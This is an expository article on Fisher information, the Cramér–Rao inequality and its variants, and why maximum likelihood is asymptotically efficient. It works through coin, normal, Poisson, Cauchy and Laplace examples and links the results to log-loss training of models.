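# The Cramér–Rao Bound and the Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood as a Benchmark for Learning

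## Likelihood, score and Fisher information

The Cramér–Rao bound is a theorem in statistics that limits how accurately anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from a given number of random observations. C. R. Rao published it in 1945 and Harald Cramér in 1946, and Maurice Fréchet and Georges Darmois derived it independently around the same time. Maximum likelihood, which Ronald Fisher made a standard method in the 1920s, estimates an unknown quantity by the value that makes the observed data most probable. With enough data and a smooth enough model, it is as accurate as the bound allows, so the two serve as a benchmark for other ways of learning from data, including the training of neural networks. The bound and the accuracy of maximum likelihood both depend on a quantity called Fisher information.

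### How well can anyone learn the bias of a coin?

A coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ is tossed n times. The obvious estimate of θ is the observed frequency, θ̂ = h/n, where h is the number of heads. Another n tosses could give a different value, so we judge the estimator, the rule that produces the estimate, by its average behaviour over many repetitions. Its bias is its average signed error, E[θ̂] − θ. Its variance is the average squared distance of θ̂ from its own mean. Its mean squared error, E[(θ̂ − θ)²], equals the squared bias plus the variance.

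If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, each toss has mean θ and variance θ(1−θ). The frequency of heads in n independent tosses is the average of these values, so it has mean θ and variance θ(1−θ)/n. It is therefore unbiased, and its mean squared error equals its variance, as *Statistical Inference* (Zuev, 2016) shows. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the mean squared error is 0.0025, so the typical error is 0.05. Halving the typical error takes four times as many tosses. The frequency is also consistent, meaning that the probability of missing θ by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as n grows.

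Could another rule do better? For particular coins, easily. A rule that ignores the tosses and always answers ½ makes no error at all when the coin is fair. There are less silly examples. After a single toss an estimator amounts to two numbers, the answer a after tails and the answer b after heads, and *An elementary approach for minimax estimation of Bernoulli proportion* (2020) gives the mean squared error of every such pair:

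(2a − 2b + 1)θ² + (b² − a² − 2a)θ + a².

The frequency has a = 0 and b = 1, so its error is θ(1−θ). With a = ¼ and b = ¾, both terms in θ vanish and the error is 1/16 for every θ. This is smaller than θ(1−θ) when θ is between about 0.07 and 0.93.

This advantage shrinks with more tosses but does not disappear. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) derives the corresponding rule for the frequency of a gene variant, where each person carries two copies of the gene and so contributes two tosses. For n tosses in all, the rule is (h + √n/2)/(n + √n), which is the frequency of heads after adding √n extra tosses, half of them heads. Its mean squared error is 1/(4(1+√n)²) at every θ. With 100 tosses, this error is lower than that of the observed frequency for θ between about 0.29 and 0.71, and 17% lower at θ = ½. With 10,000 tosses, it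 is lower only for θ between 0.43 and 0.57, and by 2% at most.

So no estimator is best for every coin. A weaker result holds for the mean of a normal distribution, where no estimator does at least as well as the sample mean for every true mean and better for some. De Lima (2025) shows this in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, following an argument that Hodges and Lehmann published in 1951, and the argument carries over to the coin. De Lima therefore calls the sample mean "best", which is too strong, since the rule with √n imaginary tosses is better over a range of coins and worse only towards the extremes. Among unbiased estimators, the frequency does have the smallest variance at every θ, by the Cramér–Rao inequality.

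Requiring an estimator to be unbiased can increase its mean squared error, because a little bias often reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. The unbiased estimator of a normal distribution's variance σ² divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by n − 1. With ten observations, its mean squared error is 0.222σ⁴ by the formula that de Lima derives. Dividing by n gives 0.190σ⁴, and dividing by n + 1 gives 0.182σ⁴, the lowest for any divisor.

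### Likelihood

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions indexed by a parameter θ with a fixed number d of components. We write f(x; θ) for the probability of the observation x under θ, or its probability density if x is continuous. The simplest example is the coin, which has d = 1, f(1; θ) = θ and f(0; θ) = 1 − θ. A normal distribution with unknown mean and variance has d = 2. A model is well-specified when it contains the distribution that the data come from, and θ₀ then denotes the true parameter. A model is identifiable when different parameters always give different distributions.

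The likelihood of independent observations x₁, …, xₙ is the product f(x₁; θ) · … · f(xₙ; θ), read as a function of θ with the data held fixed. It is not a probability distribution over θ, and its values need not add up to one. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) is the θ that maximises it. Sums are easier to differentiate than products, so in practice one maximises the log-likelihood ℓ(θ) = Σ log f(xᵢ; θ), which peaks at the same θ.

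For the coin, ℓ(θ) = h log θ + (n − h) log(1 − θ). Its derivative, h/θ − (n − h)/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = h/n, so the MLE is the observed frequency. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (Vos, 2026) uses the example of eight heads in twenty tosses. The likelihood peaks at θ = 0.4, where the data are about 1.5 times as probable as under a fair coin and about 2,000 times as probable as under θ = 0.8. For a normal distribution, the MLE of the mean is the sample mean, and the MLE of the variance is the divide-by-n estimator, which is biased.

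Maximum likelihood has practical faults, several of which Zuev lists. A maximum may not exist, or there may be more than one, and in most applications it can only be found by a numerical search, which may stop at a local peak. A nearly flat likelihood can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose each observation counts the successes in k trials, with both k and the success probability unknown. The counts 16, 18, 22, 25 and 27 give an MLE of 99 for k, but changing the 27 to 28 raises it to 190. It therefore matters how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak, and Fisher information measures this.

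### The score and its variance

The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter. For one observation it is

s(x; θ) = ∂/∂θ log f(x; θ) = f′(x; θ) / f(x; θ),

where the prime denotes a derivative in θ. One toss has score 1/θ after heads and −1/(1−θ) after tails. A positive score means that a slightly larger θ would have made the observation more probable. For eight heads in twenty tosses, the total score at θ = ½ is 16 − 24 = −8, which points to a smaller θ.

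If the data come from the distribution with parameter θ, the score at that same θ averages to zero:

E[s] = Σₓ f · (f′/f) = Σₓ f′ = d/dθ Σₓ f = d/dθ (1) = 0.

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) goes through the same steps for machine-learning models. Only the exchange of derivative and sum needs an assumption, and it can fail, for example, when the range of possible observations depends on θ. The average score is usually not zero at a wrong parameter value. For the coin it is (θ₀ − θ)/(θ(1−θ)) per toss, which is positive when θ is below the true value θ₀ and negative when θ is above it.

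Single scores still scatter around their zero mean. The Fisher information I(θ) is the variance of the score for one observation, which is E[s²] because the mean is zero. For the coin,

I(θ) = θ · (1/θ²) + (1−θ) · 1/(1−θ)² = 1/θ + 1/(1−θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)).

The Fisher information from one flip of a coin with probability θ of heads is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin, about 11 at θ = 0.1 and about 101 at θ = 0.01. For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², the log-density is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the score is (x − μ)/σ². The score has variance σ²/σ⁴, so I(μ) = 1/σ². Less noisy measurements carry more information about μ, and the amount of information does not depend on μ.

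Zuev takes the coin formula to mean that θ is easier to infer the closer it is to 0 or 1. This is true of the absolute error, but the conclusion depends on the scale. After 10,000 tosses, the frequency has a standard deviation of 0.005 for a fair coin and 0.001 for a coin with θ = 0.01, which are 1% and 10% of θ respectively. Vos calculates the information about the log-odds, log(θ/(1−θ)), instead of θ. It is θ(1−θ) per toss, which is largest for the fair coin. In general, changing the parameter from θ to ξ multiplies the information by (dθ/dξ)².

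In smooth models the same quantity is a curvature. Differentiate the identity Σₓ f s = 0 once more in θ. The result is Σₓ f′s + Σₓ f s′ = 0, and since f′ = f s, the first sum is E[s²]. Hence

I(θ) = E[−∂²/∂θ² log f(x; θ)],

the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood. High information goes with a sharp peak and low information with a blunt one. The curvature form also tends to be quicker to compute.

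Information adds up over independent examples. The log-likelihood of n examples is a sum, so its derivative is a sum of n independent scores, whose variances add. If the examples are also identically distributed, the total is n · I(θ). Twenty tosses of a fair coin carry information 80. Without independence, information does not add this way in general. For example, a second observation that copies the first adds nothing.

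When θ has d components, the score is a vector and I(θ) is its d×d covariance matrix, which equals the expected matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the matrix for one observation has 1/σ² and 1/(2σ⁴) on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

### Telling nearby distributions apart

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to another member of the model is the expected log-ratio of their densities,

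D(θ₀, θ) = E[log f(x; θ₀) − log f(x; θ)], with x drawn from the truth.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from θ₀ to θ is the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood of the true parameter θ₀ exceeds that of θ. It is never negative, and in an identifiable model it is zero only at θ = θ₀. It is not symmetric in its two arguments, so it is not strictly a distance.

Expand D in the small difference δ = θ − θ₀. At δ = 0 its value is zero. Its slope there is minus the mean score, which is zero too. Its second derivative there is the expected curvature, I(θ₀). What remains is

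D(θ₀, θ₀ + δ) ≈ ½ I(θ₀) δ², or ½ δᵀ I(θ₀) δ with several parameters.

*A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) derives the several-parameter form in an appendix that connects Fisher information with mutual information. For the normal mean with known variance, the formula gives the exact divergence at any distance. For the coin, it is accurate only when the two values of θ are close. Between θ = 0.5 and 0.51 the divergence is 0.000200 and the formula gives 0.0002, but between 0.5 and 0.9 the divergence is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.32.

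After n tosses, the expected gap in log-likelihood between truth and rival is n times D. The gap reaches 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, after some 5,000 tosses when the truth is 0.50 and the rival 0.51. When the truth is 0.10 and the rival 0.11, it takes about 1,900 tosses, because the Fisher information is higher there. More generally, the expected gap stays below ½ while |δ| is less than 1/√(n I(θ₀)), so n examples can hardly separate parameters closer together than that. For the coin, this distance is √(θ₀(1−θ₀)/n), which is both the standard deviation of the observed frequency and the smallest standard deviation that the Cramér–Rao bound allows an unbiased estimator.

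Vos rearranges the approximation as √(2D) ≈ √I(θ₀) · |δ|, so √I converts a step in the parameter into a distance between distributions that does not depend on the choice of parameter. The score changes with the parameter chosen, and dividing it by √I removes this dependence. For eight heads in twenty tosses, the score at the fair coin is −8 in terms of θ and −2 in terms of the log-odds. The information is 80 for θ and 5 for the log-odds, so dividing each score by the square root of its information gives −0.89 in both cases.

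### Log loss

Training a probabilistic model by log loss is maximum likelihood estimation. The log loss on an example is −log f(x; θ), and its average over the training set is −ℓ(θ)/n, so the parameters that minimise the average loss also maximise the likelihood. This holds for a language model learning to predict the next token as well as for the coin. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines Fisher information as the covariance of the loss gradients when the examples come from the model's own distribution. On new data, the expected log loss of the fitted model exceeds that of the true distribution by exactly the KL divergence between them. Near the truth, this divergence is approximately ½ δᵀ I(θ₀) δ, where δ is now the estimation error. Any lower limit on the size of δ with n examples therefore implies a lower limit on the excess loss.

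## The Cramér–Rao inequality and what it assumes

Let T be an unbiased estimator of θ computed from n independent examples. Under conditions that the proof brings out,

Var(T) ≥ 1/(n I(θ)).

For the coin, the right-hand side equals the variance of the observed frequency, θ(1−θ)/n, which is why no unbiased rule improves on it.

### The proof

Write p(x; θ) for the probability density of the whole sample and S = p′/p for its score, which has mean zero and variance n I(θ). Unbiasedness means that

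∫ T(x) p(x; θ) dx = θ for every θ.

Differentiate both sides in θ. The right-hand side becomes 1. The estimator T does not depend on θ, so if the derivative may pass under the integral sign, the left-hand side becomes

∫ T p′ dx = ∫ T S p dx = E[T S].

Hence E[T S] = 1. Since S has mean zero, this is the covariance of T with S, so every unbiased estimator has covariance 1 with the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a squared covariance is at most the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(T) · n I(θ), which is the bound.

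The variance of T − S/(nI) is Var(T) − 2/(nI) + 1/(nI), or Var(T) − 1/(nI). A variance cannot be negative, so the inequality follows again. Var(T) exceeds the bound by the variance of T − S/(nI), which is the part of T uncorrelated with the score.

Rao's 1945 paper, *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters* (reprinted as Rao, 1992), gives the covariance argument in half a page. Rao points out that, unlike Fisher's arguments, it does not require the estimator to be normally distributed.

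The lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Estimation* list the conditions the proof requires. The parameter ranges over an open interval, the density is differentiable in θ, the set of possible observations does not depend on θ, and the Fisher information is positive. Differentiation under the integral sign must also be valid for both p and T·p, and the condition on T·p restricts the estimator as well as the model. When the set of possible observations depends on θ, the bound can fail badly. For n observations drawn uniformly between θ and θ + 1, the lecture notes *Efficiency of estimators* mention unbiased estimators whose squared error shrinks like 1/n².

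The same steps apply when T is unbiased for some function g(θ). The right-hand side then differentiates to g′(θ) instead of 1, and the bound becomes g′(θ)²/(n I(θ)).

### Biased estimators

If T has bias b(θ), its mean is θ + b(θ), and its covariance with the score is 1 + b′(θ). Therefore

Var(T) ≥ (1 + b′(θ))²/(n I(θ)),

and the mean squared error is at least b(θ)² plus the same quantity. What matters for the variance is the slope of the bias. The rule that always answers ½ has bias ½ − θ, with slope −1, so its variance bound is zero, and it attains that. The rule that adds √n imaginary tosses has slope −1/(1+√n). Its variance, θ(1−θ)/(1+√n)², is again exactly the bound for that slope.

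The earlier example of estimating a normal variance from ten observations illustrates this in a case where no estimator is perfect. With σ = 1, each observation carries information ½ about σ², so the bound for unbiased estimators is 2/10 = 0.200. If we know the true mean, the average squared deviation from it has exactly this variance. Usually we don't know the true mean and have to use the sample mean instead. The sum of squared deviations then averages 9 instead of 10, and the estimator's bias and variance depend on the divisor.

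| Divisor | Mean of estimator | Variance | Lower bound on variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (unbiased) | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 10 (MLE) | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| 11 | 0.818 | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.033 | 0.182 |

The MLE and the estimator with divisor 11 both have a mean squared error below 0.200, which is possible because that bound applies only to unbiased estimators. Shrinking the estimate lowers the bound on its variance, and in all three rows the variance is 10/9 of the bound for that estimator.

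Rao had misgivings about unbiasedness from the start. The 1945 paper first defines the best estimator as the one most likely to fall within any given interval around the true value. No simple solution satisfies that criterion, so Rao instead minimized variance among unbiased estimators, while calling the requirement of unbiasedness "particularly defective" because it rules out slightly biased estimators with smaller variances.

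### Several parameters

With d parameters, T and S are vectors, and the same differentiation shows that their covariance matrix is the identity. The bound then applies to every weighted sum of the components: for any vector of weights a,

Var(aᵀT) ≥ aᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ a / n.

Equivalently, Cov(T) − I(θ)⁻¹/n is positive semidefinite. The lower bound on the variance of a single component Tⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of I(θ)⁻¹, divided by n. This is never smaller than 1/(n Iⱼⱼ), the bound that would hold if we knew all the other parameters.

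Not knowing a model's other parameters can raise the bound for the one being estimated. *Lower Bounds for Estimation* works out the Fisher information matrix for the Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes with a scale α and a shape β. The information is β²/α² for the scale and about 1.82/β² for the shape, and the off-diagonal entry is about −0.42/α. Inverting the matrix shows that the bound for each parameter is 11% higher when the other is unknown.

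For the normal distribution the off-diagonal entries are zero, so the bound for estimating the variance is the same whether or not we know the mean. The table above shows that with ten observations, not knowing the mean increases the variance of the best unbiased estimate by a factor of 10/9. In general the factor is n/(n−1), so the bound misses an increase that shrinks as data accumulate.

### When an estimator reaches the bound

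An unbiased T attains the bound at θ only if T − S/(nI) has no variance there, which means that T − θ = S/(nI). The score has to be a straight-line function of T, with coefficients that depend only on θ. If this holds at every θ, integrating the score over θ gives

log p(x; θ) = A(θ) T(x) + B(θ) + C(x).

Distributions of this form make up a one-parameter exponential family. Examples include the coin's distribution, the normal distribution with known variance, and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events at a constant average rate. According to *Differential Geometrical Theory of Statistics*, Fréchet had already in 1943 characterised the densities that allow equality.

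Even inside such a family, equality is rare. *Efficiency of estimators* shows that if T attains the bound for its own mean, the only other estimators that attain theirs have the form aT + b. So the average X̄ of n Poisson counts attains the bound θ/n for the rate θ, but no unbiased estimator of θ² attains its bound of 4θ³/n. The unbiased estimator with the smallest variance is X̄² − X̄/n, and *Lower Bounds for Estimation* gives its variance as 4θ³/n + 2θ²/n². At θ = 1 with ten counts, the variance is 0.420 and the bound is 0.400. With a thousand counts, the variance exceeds the bound by only 0.05%.

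Most models are not exponential families, and for such models no unbiased estimator reaches the bound at every θ for any finite n. The bound's practical value therefore depends on how close good methods come to it as n grows.

### The median against the mean

A normal distribution has the same mean and median, so either the sample mean or the sample median can estimate its centre. The sample mean has variance σ²/n, which equals the Cramér–Rao bound. In large samples, the variance of the sample median is about 1/(4n f(m)²), where f(m) is the height of the density at its median m. For the normal distribution this is πσ²/(2n), so the relative efficiency of the median is 2/π, or about 64%. The median of 1,000 observations is therefore about as accurate as the mean of 637.

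This way of scoring an estimator goes back to Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. If one method has twice the error of another at every large n, it needs four times the data to match it, so Fisher put its efficiency at 25%. He applied the idea to a choice faced by people calculating by hand, who could estimate a normal distribution's σ from either the average absolute deviation or the average squared deviation. Using absolute deviations takes 14% more observations for the same accuracy, and Fisher observed that collecting them is seldom less work than using the better formula.

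Which estimator is more efficient depends on the model. In Fisher's example, lines are drawn at random angles through a point at unit distance from a fixed line. The points where they cross the fixed line follow what is now called a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that the average of 100 crossings is no more accurate than a single crossing, so the mean has efficiency zero. In large samples, the median has variance π²/(4n), against a bound of 2/n, so its efficiency is 81%.

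### From Fisher's claim to the inequality

Fisher believed that maximum likelihood always has an efficiency of 100%. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007) traces how his argument for this changed. In the abstract of his paper, printed in November 1921, Fisher claimed that maximum likelihood always yields a sufficient statistic, one that captures everything in the sample that bears on the parameter. The claim was wrong, and it was gone from the paper published in 1922. Fisher instead admitted that he was not satisfied with the rigour of any proof he had, and invited readers to form their own opinion.

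In 1925 Fisher gave a second argument, which comes close to the inequality. He split the variance of the score into a part explained by the value of the estimator T and a remainder. If T is normal with mean θ and a variance V that does not depend on θ, the first part is 1/V. The remainder cannot be negative, so 1/V is at most the information in the sample. The argument's weakness is that Fisher treated approximately normal estimators as exactly normal.

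The proofs of the 1940s removed this assumption. Fréchet taught the inequality in a Paris lecture course in the winter of 1939 and published it in 1943, two years before Rao. Darmois and Rao independently extended it to several parameters in 1945, and Cramér published his version in a textbook.

### Why the inequality does not prove the large-sample claim

The Cramér–Rao inequality did not prove Fisher right, though it seemed to. Beran (1995), in *The Role of Hajek's Convolution Theorem in Statistical Theory*, reconstructs the reasoning. Statisticians believed that a good estimator's bias becomes negligible in large samples, and that the error of the MLE tends to a normal distribution with variance 1/(n I(θ)). Combined with the inequality, these beliefs suggest two statements that are both false in general. The first is that no estimator can have a mean squared error that, multiplied by n,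 converges to a value below 1/I(θ). The second is that the MLE's mean squared error, multiplied by n, converges to exactly 1/I(θ).

The problem with the first is the slope of the bias. The bias can be tiny or even zero at a given θ and still change steeply around it. The bound for a biased estimator contains (1 + b′)², so if b′ is close to −1, the bound is close to zero, however small b is. Estimators that exploit this have an asymptotic variance below 1/I(θ) at isolated parameter values. Harold Hotelling had raised this possibility with Fisher in letters in 1930. According to *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (2008), Cramér rigorously proved the part of Fisher's programme about the MLE's own accuracy, but the part about competing estimators is false if taken literally.

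The second statement is complicated by the fact that an estimator's variance can differ from the variance of its limiting distribution. The MLE of a coin's log-odds, log(h/(n−h)) for h heads in n tosses, is an example. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, all n tosses are heads with probability θⁿ, and the estimate is then infinite. Its mean squared error is therefore infinite for every n, even though the distribution of its error approaches a normal one with exactly the variance that Fisher predicted. Beran notes that a bounded loss deals with problems of this sort. The difference also matters for estimators that compete with the MLE. The inequality bounds an estimator's variance at each n, but the variance of its limiting distribution can be smaller, so the bound may not hold for the limiting distribution.

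### Chapman and Robbins: no derivative

The proof compares p at θ with p at an infinitesimally different parameter. Chapman and Robbins (1951), in *Minimum Variance Estimation Without Regularity Assumptions*, compare it with p at a parameter some finite distance δ away. Define R = p(x; θ+δ)/p(x; θ) − 1, which plays the part of the score. Its mean under θ is zero, because both densities integrate to one. For an unbiased T, E[T R] = (θ + δ) − θ = δ. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

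Var(T) ≥ δ²/E[R²],

and since this holds for every allowed δ, one may choose the δ that makes the right-hand side largest. The only requirement is that observations impossible under θ are also impossible under θ + δ. As δ shrinks to zero in a smooth model, E[R²] approaches δ² n I(θ) and the Cramér–Rao bound reappears, so the new bound is never weaker. John Hammersley had found it independently in 1950. It applies even to a parameter that takes only whole-number values, where there is nothing to differentiate.

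It can also be sharper in a smooth model. We can again estimate θ², using ten Poisson counts with θ = 1. The numerator is now (2δ + δ²)², the squared change in θ², and E[R²] is exp(10δ²) − 1. The ratio peaks at 0.419 when δ is about 0.095, so a finite step closes nearly the whole gap between the Cramér–Rao bound of 0.400 and the best unbiased estimator's variance of 0.420.

### Van Trees: no unbiasedness

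The Chapman–Robbins bound still covers only unbiased estimators. Harry Van Trees published an inequality in 1968 that covers every estimator, at the price of limiting its average error over a range of parameters instead of its error at one. Choose a prior density q(θ) that falls to zero at both ends of the range, and let J = ∫ q′(θ)²/q(θ) dθ, which is large when the prior is narrow. Then for any T, biased or not,

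average of E[(T − θ)²] over q ≥ 1/(n · average of I(θ) over q + J).

The prior here is only a set of weights, and nothing requires the true θ to be random.

*The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* (Gassiat and Stoltz, 2024) shows that the result is itself a Cramér–Rao bound, which explains why bias drops out. The argument treats the data and the parameter as one random pair and shifts their joint distribution so that every θ decreases by t while the data keep their distribution. The mean of T − θ then rises by exactly t for any T, because T depends only on the data. So T − θ is, up to a constant, an unbiased estimator of t, and the information about t in the pair is the denominator above. Because q must vanish at the ends, the shift causes no trouble there.

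For the coin, let the prior follow a squared cosine that peaks at θ = ½ and reaches zero at 0.4 and 0.6. A squared cosine of half-width w has J = π²/w², which is 987 here, and the average information is 4.02 per toss. With 10,000 tosses, no rule can have an average mean squared error below 0.0000243. The observed frequency has an average error of 0.0000249, so no rule can improve on it by more than about 2.4% on average over this range. The rule with √n imaginary tosses achieves most of that possible improvement, with an error of 0.0000245. With 100 tosses the inequality is much less useful, because the prior contributes 987 to the information and the data only 402. The lower bound is then 0.0007, while the frequency has an error of 0.0025.

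In large samples, one can narrow the prior around a point of interest and keep J negligible, provided the prior's width shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) narrows the same squared-cosine prior in this way to bound the error of any estimator of an entropy from noisy pairwise judgments. Gassiat and Stoltz use shrinking priors to prove that no estimator beats the inverse Fisher information throughout a small neighbourhood of a parameter value, although an estimator can beat it at a single point.

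## Why maximum likelihood attains the bound in large samples

Few models have an unbiased estimator that reaches the Cramér–Rao bound at a finite n. The maximum-likelihood estimator gets there in the limit for a much wider class. If θ₀ is the true parameter of a regular model, then

√n(θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, I(θ₀)⁻¹).

The arrow means convergence in distribution. As n grows, the probability that the scaled error falls in any given interval approaches that interval's probability under the normal distribution. So in large samples θ̂ is roughly normal around θ₀ with variance 1/(n I(θ₀)), which is the bound.

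### Finding the right neighbourhood

The proof begins with consistency. The log-likelihood at θ₀ minus the log-likelihood at a wrong value θ, divided by n, is an average of independent terms with mean D(θ₀, θ). By the law of large numbers, this average converges to its mean, which is positive if the model is identifiable. So θ₀ eventually has a higher likelihood than any single wrong value, and hence than every value in any finite list of wrong values.

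A continuum of rival values of θ is harder to handle, because at every n a different one might have a higher likelihood than θ₀ by chance. The lecture notes *Efficient Likelihood Estimation and Related Tests* give Abraham Wald's 1949 theorem, which rules this out. The theorem assumes that θ ranges over a closed and bounded set, and that a single function of x with a finite mean exceeds log f(x; θ) − log f(x; θ₀) for every θ.

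The notes also give an example, due to Thomas Ferguson, where the second assumption fails. With probability θ an observation is uniform on [−1, 1], and with probability 1 − θ it comes from a triangular spike centred on θ. The half-width of the spike is (1−θ)exp(1 − (1−θ)⁻⁴), so it narrows very fast as θ approaches 1. Centring the spike on the largest observation raises the log-likelihood by about (1−θ)⁻⁴. This gain grows faster than n, so it outweighs the drop in log-likelihood from the other observations, and the MLE converges to 1 whatever the true θ.

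Cramér's proof concerns only the likelihood near θ₀, so it does not need to locate the global maximum. On any small sphere around θ₀, the log-likelihood is below its value at θ₀ with probability tending to one, so a local maximum lies inside. This maximum need not be the global one. Suppose half the data come from N(0, 1) and half from N(μ, σ²). If μ equals one observation, the likelihood grows without bound as σ shrinks to zero, so the model has no MLE, yet it still has a consistent local maximum. According to the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006), some models satisfy Cramér's conditions and have a unique MLE that is inconsistent. The limit theorem is therefore about the local maximum near θ₀, which in most familiar models is also the MLE.

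### Expanding the score

The log-likelihood ℓ has slope zero at an interior maximum, so ℓ′(θ̂) = 0. The mean value theorem relates this slope to the slope at the truth:

0 = ℓ′(θ₀) + ℓ″(θ•)(θ̂ − θ₀),

for some θ• between θ̂ and θ₀. Solving for the error and multiplying by √n gives

√n(θ̂ − θ₀) = [ℓ′(θ₀)/√n] / [−ℓ″(θ•)/n].

The numerator is a sum of n independent scores divided by √n. Each score has mean zero and variance I(θ₀), so by the central limit theorem the numerator tends to N(0, I(θ₀)).

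The denominator is an average curvature. At θ₀, the law of large numbers implies that this average converges to the expected curvature, which is again I(θ₀). The point θ• depends on the data, but it converges to θ₀ because the estimator is consistent, and the smoothness condition ensures that the average curvature at θ• has the same limit.

Dividing a normal variable with variance I by the constant I gives a variable with variance I/I² = 1/I. With d parameters, the same steps with matrices give the covariance matrix I⁻¹.

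The expansion also says that

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ ℓ′(θ₀)/(n I(θ₀)),

with an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. An unbiased estimator attains the Cramér–Rao bound exactly when this holds as an equality, so the MLE meets the condition for equality approximately. Each example moves the estimate by its own score divided by n I.

This gives a short cut when the likelihood is awkward. For the centre of a Cauchy distribution, the log-likelihood has at least one false peak in about 27% of large samples. Instead of searching among the peaks, one can start from the sample median m and take a single step of the size that the expansion prescribes:

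m + (4/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)/(1 + (xᵢ − m)²).

The median alone has an efficiency of 81%, and this one correction makes the estimator asymptotically efficient. The same correction works for any starting estimator whose error shrinks like 1/√n.

### What each step assumes

The table lists each condition next to the step that requires it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, a textbook chapter, works through the failures that occur with a bounded mean, a uniform distribution and a growing number of parameters.

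| Condition | Step that needs it | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable model | Consistency | If a normal mean is a + b, the data determine only the sum. |
| Fixed number of parameters | Consistency | If n pairs of normal measurements each have their own mean, the MLE of their common variance tends to half the true value. |
| True parameter in the interior | Slope zero at the MLE | If a normal mean cannot be negative and equals 0, the MLE is exactly 0 in half of all samples. |
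| Range of observations independent of θ | Mean score of zero | For a uniform distribution on [0, θ], the MLE is the largest observation, and its error shrinks like 1/n. |
| Smooth density with a dominated remainder | Curvature at θ• | For a density proportional to exp(−\|x−θ\|^¼), the curvature near the peak has no finite mean, and the error shrinks like n^(−2/3). |
| Finite, invertible information | Division by I | If a normal mean is θ³ and θ₀ = 0, the information is zero and the error shrinks like n^(−1/6). |
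| Independent examples | Both limit theorems | If every observation copies the first, the error never shrinks. |
| Well-specified model | Same I above and below | If the model assumes variance 1 and the data have variance 4, the variance of the sample mean is four times 1/(n I). |

Some of these conditions are stronger than necessary. One is "dominated remainder", which requires that some function of x with a finite mean exceed the third derivative of log f(x; θ) for all θ near θ₀. The examples also need not share one distribution, as de Lima notes, provided that no small group of them dominates the sum of scores. They can even depend on one another, as in an adaptive experiment, where the researcher chooses each setting based on earlier results. *Asymptotic properties of adaptive designs through differentiability in quadratic mean* (2023) proves the normal limit for such data when the log-likelihood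 is concave and the accumulated information per example converges to a fixed, invertible matrix.

The condition on the range of observations excludes some neural networks. An implicit generative model turns random noise into data by passing it through a network. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the data, the model can only produce points on a thin surface, whose position depends on the parameters. Zhang, Hayes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spread Divergence* that any data point off the surface has zero likelihood, so the likelihood is not a continuous function of the parameters and gradient-based maximum likelihood fails. To fix this, they add noise from the same distribution to the data and to the model's output, which spreads both over the whole space.

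Statisticians disagree about how much these failures matter. Le Cam (1990) collected examples of what the paper calls the "disquieting features" of maximum likelihood, most of them with independent, identically distributed data. Elsewhere Le Cam wrote that the method is justifiable only for "extremely regular" families. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates* argues instead that one can hardly do better for most models in practical use. Both views can be right, because the counterexamples show that using maximum likelihood guarantees nothing by itself, and most standard textbook families satisfy the conditions.

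### A weaker condition that allows a kink

The derivation above used up to three derivatives of log f at every x. Le Cam (1970), in *On the Assumptions Used to Prove Asymptotic Normality of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, replaced them with one derivative that only has to exist on average over x. A model is differentiable in quadratic mean at θ if there is a function s(x) such that

∫ [√f(x; θ+h) − √f(x; θ) − ½ h s(x) √f(x; θ)]² dx = o(h²) as h → 0.

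Here o(h²) is a quantity that vanishes faster than h². The bracket is the error of a straight-line approximation to √f. This error may be large at a few values of x as long as the integral of its square is small. According to *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), Cramér's conditions imply this condition. The function s then serves as the score, and its zero mean and finite variance I(θ) follow without extra assumptions.

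The condition has a simple consequence for the squared Hellinger distance between two densities, the integral of (√f − √g)². Lin, Martin and Yang (2019), in *On optimal designs for non-regular models*, express it as

squared Hellinger distance between θ and θ + h ≈ ¼ I(θ) h².

The derivation above does not work for the Laplace distribution, whose density ½ exp(−|x−θ|) has a sharp point at θ. The log-likelihood is −Σ|xᵢ − θ| plus a constant, and a median of the sample maximises it (any value between the middle two, if the number of observations is even). The score of an observation is +1 if it lies above θ and −1 if it lies below, so I(θ) = 1. But the second derivative of the log-density is zero wherever it exists, so the denominator in the derivation would be zero.

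The squared Hellinger distance for a shift h is 2 − 2(1 + |h|/2)exp(−|h|/2). At h = 0.1 this is 0.00242, close to the 0.0025 given by the formula Ih²/4 with I = 1, and the agreement improves as h shrinks. The kink in each observation's log-likelihood does not prevent this approximation from working in large samples, because the kinks fall at different values of θ. The total score is the number of observations above θ minus the number below. As θ increases, the score drops by 2 at each observation, and with many observations these drops approximate a straight line with slope −n near θ₀. The average slope per observation is therefore about −1, which matches I = 1, even though each log-likelihood has zero curvature away from its kink.

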